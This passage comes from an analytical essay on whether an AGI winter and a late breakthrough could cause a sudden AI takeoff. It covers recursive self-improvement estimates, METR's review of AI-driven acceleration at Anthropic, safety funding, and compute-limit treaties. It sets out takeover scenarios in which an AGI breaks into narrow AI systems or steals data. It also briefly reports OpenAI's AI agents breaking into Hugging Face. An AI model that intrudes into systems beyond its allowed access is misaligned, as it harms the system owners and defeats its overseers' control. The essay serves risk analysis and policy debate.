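Spare computers and data would not cause a takeoff until someone found a way to use them. In the 2014 comment, a small stimulus sets off an intelligence explosion, but this combines two events that could happen separately. Researchers could find the idea that general AI had lacked and suddenly make AI much more capable, even if AI never did any research itself. Or AI could become good enough at AI research that each improvement helped to find the next, even without a fundamentally new idea.

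### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's book has a formula that covers both events. The reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought human organisations had high recalcitrance, because people put enormous effort into running them better but humanity's total capacity grows by only perhaps a couple of percent a year.

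The formula predicts nothing by itself, since the only way to measure recalcitrance is to compare effort with progress. One participant in the group asked why it should be a quotient rather than some other function. But it helps sort the arguments, since finding a missing piece would lower recalcitrance, while AI that does research would raise optimisation power.

Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of AI algorithms, meaning how hard they are to improve, could be very low if only one insight was missing and everything else was ready. He also described how a system might improve without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI has one part that uses special methods for particular problems and another that reasons generally, and it always uses the better answer. Improving the general part has no visible effect until it overtakes the special methods. In this made-up example, the special methods gain two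 points a year while the general part doubles each year.

| Year | Special methods | General part | Whole system | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 102 | 20 | 102 | 2% |
| 2 | 104 | 40 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 106 | 80 | 106 | 2% |
| 4 | 108 | 160 | 160 | 51% |
| 5 | 110 | 320 | 320 | 100% |

The general part improved at the same rate throughout, with no extra effort in year 4. But an observer who tested only the whole system would conclude in year 3 that AI had almost stalled.

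A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that this case shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to expect low recalcitrance. That is right, but such a mistake is enough to leave people unprepared. An AGI winter would make the mistake easier, because general methods would have to outperform superhuman narrow systems before their progress became visible. If the special methods in the table started at 400 instead of 100, the general part would stay hidden until year 6 and then appear at 640.

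The example has only one field. In reality, narrow systems would be excellent in some fields and poor or absent in others, and a general system would overtake the poor ones first. If their scores ranged from 20 to 400, it would overtake the last more than four years after the first. Someone would also have to fund the general part during the years when it added nothing, and in an AGI winter that money has gone.

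The same participant found a last key insight conceivable but thought that such things rarely happen on a large scale. The participant also saw nothing about intelligence that made one especially likely, since people could say of any unfinished project that it needs only one last key insight.

### An undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that intelligence is a special case, with a fairly simple core that large language models lack and nobody has found. His test of general ability is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people do this, but Byrnes expects language models never will, however much developers add to them.

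His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning method repeated many times. Its design has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain. So a general learning method exists, though neuroscientists still disagree about how it works.

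Byrnes guesses that the method's discovery is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could then run a human-level system at human speed, and that training one would take about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to use the method. Once such a system did anything impressive, he expects reaching superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years.

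If Byrnes is right, the trigger in the 2014 comment is realistic, including the part about a small project. His version doesn't need an intelligence explosion, because the new method itself supplies most of the ability. It doesn't need a winter either, because investors could keep funding language models heavily until a small group made them obsolete.

The compute estimate is the easiest part to dispute. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. If a model needs a one-byte parameter for each, it needs 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times what a 32-gigabyte gaming card holds. This objection isn't decisive, because Byrnes based his figure on what he thinks the brain computes rather than on a count of its connections. But a small project might still need a data centre, and therefore a backer.

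### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a much better kind of AI could be possible even though nobody has found it, despite the money it would make. He concedes that valuable ideas rarely go unused for years, but gives examples of ones that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians could not tell from how long the problem had gone unsolved whether the proof would be complicated.

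A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The long wait supports Byrnes's point that a prize can go unclaimed for a very long time. But AI's role casts some doubt on his claim that language models will help find the new learning method only in the way that ordinary programming tools do. If AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may well help find a better learning method.

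Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the more general objection in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse version is easier to make and almost as valuable, so when many people are competing, one of them will sell it first, and it will transform the world almost as much as the better version would. Christiano therefore predicted that world economic output will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it ever doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

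Yudkowsky answered Christiano in a published exchange in 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse version usually comes first but denied that it has nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to but produced very little power. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, by Yudkowsky's estimate, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

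Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers will work on it directly and should therefore improve it step by step. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought that if a few genes made the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, a small change in design can make a system capable in many fields at once, whether evolution or a developer makes the change.

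Byrnes argues that progress would be smooth only if something slowed it down after the new method began to do impressive things and before it became superintelligent, and he cannot see what would. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games only by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a long time to reach the level of a skilled human, but little longer to go far beyond it. Even weak language models were useful because they gained a great deal of human knowledge by imitating human writing, but a system that started from nothing would look like a toy for most of its development.

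The record of language models favours Christiano so far. Slightly worse models came first, people bought them, and the revenue paid for better ones. But his argument for continuous progress depends on many people trying to build AGI. It is weakest in an AGI winter, when few people would be trying, and so fewer would be making and selling slightly worse versions.

### What could hold back small beginnings

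In superheated water, surface tension destroys small bubbles and lets large ones grow. The analogy fits AI only if something destroys small attempts at general AI and lets large ones grow. A shortage of ideas would not have this effect, because if a researcher publishes half of an idea and then loses funding, someone else can still complete it.

Money is a more plausible cause of a sudden takeoff. Suppose nobody will buy a general system until it is about as good as the narrow tools on the market. A project that falls short spends money without earning any and has to close. One that reaches that level can use its earnings to buy more computers and improve further. Better narrow tools would raise this barrier, as they did for the hidden part of Bostrom's system.

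Cheaper computing would lower the barrier to a takeoff. According to a reply to Byrnes, training a model with as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. A researcher could eventually pay for that out of an ordinary grant, without needing customers. Superheated water behaves similarly, because the hotter it gets, the smaller the bubble that can start it boiling. A longer winter would thus build up the potential for a larger jump but also make an early takeoff more likely, which limits how large the jump could become.

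General AI in 2026 is already past this barrier, since customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for it. If its funding collapsed, the existing models would stay on sale, and customers would immediately buy a modest improvement to one of them. The barrier would still apply to a new kind of AI that started out worse than language models. Byrnes expects the method he thinks is missing to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models cannot.

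### When improvements feed on one another

AI that improves AI raises the optimisation power in Bostrom's formula. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google's search engine to show how far most products are from crossover. The company's staff spend only about 0.5% of their working time searching, so making the search engine 10% faster to use would save them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

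Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. This depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

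The equation has the same form as the one that Whitfill and colleagues used to study a compute slowdown, but E now stands for research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of the software, λ the benefit of extra effort and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and r equals λ/β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

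| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1 | about 15 years |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 6, 4.5, 3.4 | about 23 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in r therefore determines whether that gain takes most of a generation or two years. When r is 1.4, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, so any number of doublings would take no more than 25 months in total. Infinite progress in two years is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point as the software approaches physical limits.

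Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their group includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

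Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get an r of about 1.4, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On those figures, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This is slower than the "months or less" of a sudden takeoff, and people could watch the pace rising for much of that time.

The estimates could be wrong for three reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could overstate or understate the true effort. They also left out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true r could be higher. The most important problem for the AGI winter scenario is that the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some software improvements help only in very large models. The transformer, for example, gives large gains when developers use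 a lot of compute but fairly small ones otherwise. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than in the historical data if the stock of machines is fixed or growing slowly, as in a winter.

### Limits on the feedback

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. A laboratory that devotes all its machines to testing can then do at most 100 informative tests in the time the largest run would take. Adding a million AI researchers does not raise this limit. More efficient software doesn't raise it either, because it also makes the largest run more powerful, and an informative test still needs at least 1% of that run's compute.

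The limited data available suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if tests had to grow in this way, but nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work in a huge model, but developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want AI companies to report how they divide their spending between researchers and experiments.

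Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, which allows only about four generations a year if each has to wait for the one before. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

After a late breakthrough, the research workforce could also jump in size, which the equation was not built to handle. During a boom, the workforce grows gradually as AI takes over more tasks. OpenAI alone has the machines to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a human researcher's daily work corresponds to perhaps 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI needed as much computing power per token as today's models, those machines could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

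With the average λ of 1.4, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. That is a reason to distrust the equation at this scale, and economists have checked such models against growth of only a few percent a year. A thousand researchers who start on the same day will often try the same things, and they will also have to wait for ideas that come one after another. A late breakthrough would probably bring a burst of progress in the first months, as the new workforce found whatever the old one had missed, and then slower progress limited by how fast experiments could be run.

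### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Two AI companies have recently provided evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. The more detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

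They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are handled, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

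METR's tentative view that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up allows a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to crossover. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40%, of current progress. METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a share of 18% to 53%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. Most of this help still comes through people using AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI could not make the most important contributions to training on its own.

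Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. Kwa, whose colleagues at METR partly disagree, explains how the two figures could both be true. If programming is no longer the bottleneck in research, engineers can test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

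Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment.

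The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile, because Google seems to have relied less than Anthropic on AI working with little supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Google's figure implies roughly 12% for code changes, though the measures differ. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so the amount of code it writes is weak evidence of how fast research is moving.

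Both sides of the comparison also have weaknesses. METR was independent, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its researchers had found most useful. They warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Google assessed itself, and a month later its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

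The feedback seems real but too weak so far to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in September and thought newer systems were probably approaching the threshold. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this finding. A feedback-driven takeoff could therefore begin without a prior winter or the discovery of a missing piece.

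The Anthropic case also shows that acceleration inside a company can be hard to see from outside, so even a fairly gradual process can surprise the public. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The speed-up became clear only with the unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this in November.

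### Whether coding tools would end a winter gradually

Coding assistants sell well and already help to build new models, so they would probably survive an AGI winter as narrow products. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how such help leads to a gradual takeoff. Early systems speed up research a little, later ones more, and systems near human level do most of the research. The alternative is that a single insight turns AI from a pattern-matcher into something truly intelligent, with no steps in between.

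Better tools would shorten the wait for such an insight. Suppose that finding it takes 1,000 person-years of work at today's productivity, and that 50 researchers are still looking. They would need 20 years without better tools, but just under nine if tools made them 20% more productive each year. If a dollar buys 35% more compute each year, the same budget would buy about 14 times as much compute as today by the earlier date, and about 400 times as much by the later one. An earlier discovery would therefore mean far less spare hardware to use it on.

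But the researchers would also be about five times as productive when they made the discovery, so they could develop it about five times as fast, and the takeoff itself might be quicker. If finding the insight depends on deep thought rather than on writing and testing programs, the tools would not shorten the wait much but would still speed up the work afterwards, which would give people the least warning.

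The danger is greatest if narrow AI takes over nearly all of AI research but one human ability remains essential, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. A discovery that let AI do the last tenth would remove that limit, so, as with better hand-offs between specialists, a small gain in one place would make the whole system far more effective. This is the most plausible form of the late trigger because AI would need to gain only one missing ability before it could speed up its own development.

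There would be some warning of the takeoff, however. Research would already be going several times as fast as before, and the people involved would know exactly which task was holding it up. They would have every reason to work on that task, and investors to fund them. General AI would be unlikely to stay unfashionable for long once narrow AI could do 90% of the research needed to build it, so the winter would probably end before AI gained the last ability it needed.

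Automating AI research might also fail to produce general ability quickly. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that most work leaves no record to practise on. A successful negotiation, for example, leaves only a few people's descriptions of it, whereas programming leaves the code itself. AI systems doing research inside a data centre could raise their test scores without being able to tell whether they had improved at anything outside it. Reed doubts that simulations would help, because much of the necessary information depends on how customers and rivals would react, and isn't available until they react.

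This objection is strong against an explosion that begins today inside one laboratory, but weaker against one that follows a long AGI winter. By then narrow systems would have spent years designing drugs, driving cars and trading shares, and would have recorded what worked. A general system built after the winter could train on those records, but they would belong to hundreds of different companies. Buying them or persuading their owners to share them would be slow, so the system could get them quickly only by stealing them.

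## Whether an AGI winter would lower or raise the danger

The 2014 commenter thought an AGI winter would make AI more dangerous, and concluded that society should prevent one by investing heavily in general AI and in ways to control it. If general AI never falls far behind narrow AI, a late discovery would cause only a small jump in ability. But this investment would probably make general AI arrive sooner, leaving people less time to learn how to control it.

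### Two replies from 2014

The commenter who had suggested that people join useful AIs as they go along also doubted this remedy. In this commenter's model, the danger comes from having superhuman narrow systems without a general one, so spending less on narrow AI would reduce the danger just as well. It would also leave fewer computers for a late AGI to take over. The logic is sound, but drug companies and banks buy narrow systems because they work, and only a worldwide law could stop them.

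The same reply suggested that a quick jump might be good if it averted an arms race. Rivals at nearly the same level have a reason to skip safety tests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. If the leader instead went from a first working AGI to superintelligence in one month, the rival would have no time to race.

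But the winner would have no time for tests either, and in the 2014 scenario the winner is a small project without safeguards. A sudden jump would also replace the risks of a race with those of a monopoly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. They work at MIRI, which organised the 2014 reading group.

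### What the extra time is worth

Grunewald said he would be relieved to see an AI winter, even though he would probably lose his job in AI governance. He thought humanity was completely unprepared for transformative AI and that a winter would be far better than some of the alternatives.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what the time might buy. It treats safety research as a growing stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger of every later AI system:

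monthly danger = (danger from using current AI + danger from advancing it) × e^(−S)

Gan chose the rate of learning so that a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, figures assumed in an example by the AI Futures Project. At that rate, two years of safety research would reduce the danger of a given later system to about 13% of what it would otherwise have been. If safety researchers lost all their computers, they would learn half as fast under Gan's formula, and the danger would fall only to 36%. If they lost their salaries too, the winter might not reduce the danger at all.

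The knowledge also has to apply to the AI that eventually arrives. The late discovery could produce a system quite unlike those researchers had studied, and methods for inspecting language models might not work on it. If only half the knowledge carried over, two years of full-speed research would again leave 36% of the danger. Inspectors, security standards and laws might carry over better, since they depend less on how a system works inside.

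Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They would want safety researchers to have been solving relevant problems for years before development resumed. A winter of unknown length would make that hard to plan.

### Who would pay for safety research

Many donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies. Todd (2024) warned in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that a crash could halve their capital. The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is a precedent. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into organisations and people working on AI's dangers, most of it as an investment in Anthropic. Some recipients did not know whether they could keep spending the money or would have to give it back, according to The Seattle Times'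 *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI*.

The sums at stake are now much larger. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to help investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, is funded by a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's head expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

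Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A week after the sale, the shares had fallen 11%, which cut the pledge's value by about $12 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, so it is unclear how much funding AI safety would lose in a crash.

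Todd's one consolation is that, if a crash also means slower AI progress, safety work becomes less urgent just as the money for it shrinks. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum post about the same donors, argues the opposite, that money is needed most if AGI goes badly and that AI shares may crash in that case too.

Todd's consolation holds if danger and share prices rise again together over several years. In the AGI winter scenario they would not, because the takeoff follows the discovery within months. By the time donors were rich again, it would be too late to train researchers or build institutions. Donors would need to fund that work during the quiet years, when they would have the least money.

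### Credibility and scattered researchers

Todd also expected a crash to make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists and make new policies harder to pass for some years. He did not think this reaction would be rational, because a 50% fall in AI shares would push back his forecast of transformative AI by only a couple of years. Some critics already dismiss the warnings. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, reads them as a sign of desperation in a failing business.

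In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) thinks effective altruism (EA), a charitable movement that supports much of the work on AI safety, would deserve to lose credibility after a crash. Bouchard hopes a crash would make EA members rethink their belief that AGI is near, and does not expect their funding to run out. One commenter agreed that members were probably overestimating how close AGI was, but argued that even a 10% chance would justify their work.

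Whether a crash should change anyone's mind about AI depends on its cause. If it happened because larger models had stopped improving, people who had forecast AGI within a few years would have been wrong about the date. If it happened only because lenders had withdrawn, it would be poor evidence about AI's abilities. Neither kind of crash would show that a later AGI would be safe, but the public may not draw these distinctions.

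A winter would also scatter AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research that leads towards superintelligence, few enough for governments to track. Many now work at a handful of well-known companies that outsiders can question and sometimes inspect. After a collapse they would move to start-ups, universities and other industries.

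Some researchers would keep working on AGI after a crash. In a discussion of the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, one participant expected computing to stay cheap for at least three years. The remaining researchers would have concluded that enlarging existing models was a dead end, and with less pressure to release products, they could try new designs. These conditions would suit the small, unwatched team in the 2014 scenario.

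### Defences and weak points

A sceptic argued in 2014 that the scenario made AGI look too strong. People imagine AGI attacking the technology of their own day, like a rider with a machine gun among Roman soldiers, but the sceptic pointed out that by then people would have narrow AIs of their own.

A long winter strengthens this argument. Scher and colleagues doubt that society can rely on defence, partly because attackers may get new AI tools before defenders have repaired every weakness. If general AI did not advance for ten years, banks and power companies could use narrow AI to find and fix faults in their software. But Scher and colleagues also expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker however long defenders have to prepare.

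Narrow systems could also remove a safeguard that people provide without noticing it, which is that some harmful projects need their cooperation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a new chemical weapon. At present that person must find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A completely obedient AI with a chemist's skill would make this unnecessary, and a hostile AGI could use it in the same way.

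The AGI would not need to control every system. Suppose it tries to break into 500 superhuman narrow systems, each with an independent 99% chance of resisting. The chance that all 500 resist is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. But the AGI might gain very little from breaking into a system that only plans delivery routes.

Access to the systems therefore matters more than their number. An intruder could do little with a protein-design program in a locked laboratory where a chemist approves every order, but could do a lot with the same program sold as an online service connected to automatic manufacturing. Companies save money by removing the chemist, so without regulation the second arrangement will probably become common.

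A financial crash might speed up the adoption of existing AI. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, expects that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and that unemployment would stay high for years. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes research suggesting that businesses are especially likely to replace workers with machines during recessions. Existing AI could therefore take over more of the economy while AI development stalled. On balance, a world full of narrow AI looks more likely to be exploited by an AGI than to stop it, unless someone has restricted access to the most dangerous systems.

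### Turning to narrow AI on purpose

Aguirre wants governments to choose narrow AI instead of leaving the choice to investors. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He calls systems with only one or two of these properties Tool AI, and would let companies keep building them. AlphaGo, for example, was highly capable but narrow and easy to control.

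His main limit would hold each AI's computing to 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in total, including training, and to 10^20 FLOP per second. Most specialist models would be far below the cap. AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. Chips could enforce the rules by reporting their location, blocking connections to unapproved chips and shutting down without a regularly renewed licence. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence.

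Scher and colleagues propose a stricter treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would explicitly allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

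An overhang could still build up under either plan, because better methods do more with the same computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could do in five years what would take 243 times as much computing today. Progress can also jump, as it did when the transformer cut the computing needed 7.2-fold. Aguirre accepts that governments might have to lower his computing caps over time. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better general methods, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

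Hardware is the other part of the overhang. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during an agreed pause, and computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so after two years a country has 16 times the computing power and can do research four times as fast. If it secretly broke the agreement, it would catch up with the frozen leader in 5.7 months instead of 12. In Gan's example, the two countries would find the agreement worth keeping for only about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring were halved. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a more drastic option, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips.

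Spare computing can also make AI safer if someone controls how companies use it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a laboratory that normally spends half its computing on improving AI. If it waits a year while its computing quadruples, it can then follow its original schedule with only an eighth of its computing. If it devotes the waiting year and all the computing it saves afterwards to safety research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

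| | Market collapse | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest legal training run | No limit | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Existing chips | Anyone can buy or rent them | Built-in locks and licences | Monitored facilities for all but small groups |
| Research into better general methods | No limit | Mostly unrestricted | Banned |
| Narrow AI | Investors decide | Encouraged | Allowed |

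A market collapse imposes none of these limits, because it happens when investors decide that general AI is unprofitable, not when anyone decides that it is dangerous. No rule would reserve the idle data centres for safety research. A collapse does have two advantages. It would slow chip production, which Gan's pause would not, and it needs no agreement between rival governments.

A crash could lead to deliberate limits on AI. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that weakened companies would find it harder to resist regulation and that the public would be angry about the waste. Todd's prediction that the subject would lose its urgency seems more convincing. People who had just lost their savings would probably demand stricter rules on lending and see little reason to restrict a technology that had apparently failed.

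### Signs that the scenario is under way

Each of the scenario's five links would leave evidence that outsiders could look for.

1. Collapse. The largest technology companies cut their AI spending by half or more, and their larger models are no better than smaller ones. Falling share prices are a weaker sign. Krugman reported in November that shares in the biggest data-centre operators were 27% below their peak, but those companies were still planning to spend more.

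2. Diversion. Companies that train models from scratch on one field's data raise more money each year while developers of general models raise less. A boom in tuned versions of general models would not count.

3. Narrow superintelligence. In several important fields, specialist systems outperform both the best human experts and the newest general models, and their lead over the general models grows.

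4. Build-up. The rent for AI chips falls almost to the cost of running them, while manufacturers keep bringing out much better ones. Cheap rents alone would be a weaker sign, since a surplus of ageing chips soon shrinks.

5. Trigger. The computing needed to reach a fixed score on a broad test suddenly falls much faster than threefold a year. A small group might keep such a discovery secret, in which case the first sign could be an unknown customer renting a very large number of chips. Someone would have to keep running the tests and checking the rental records through years when general AI seemed to be going nowhere.
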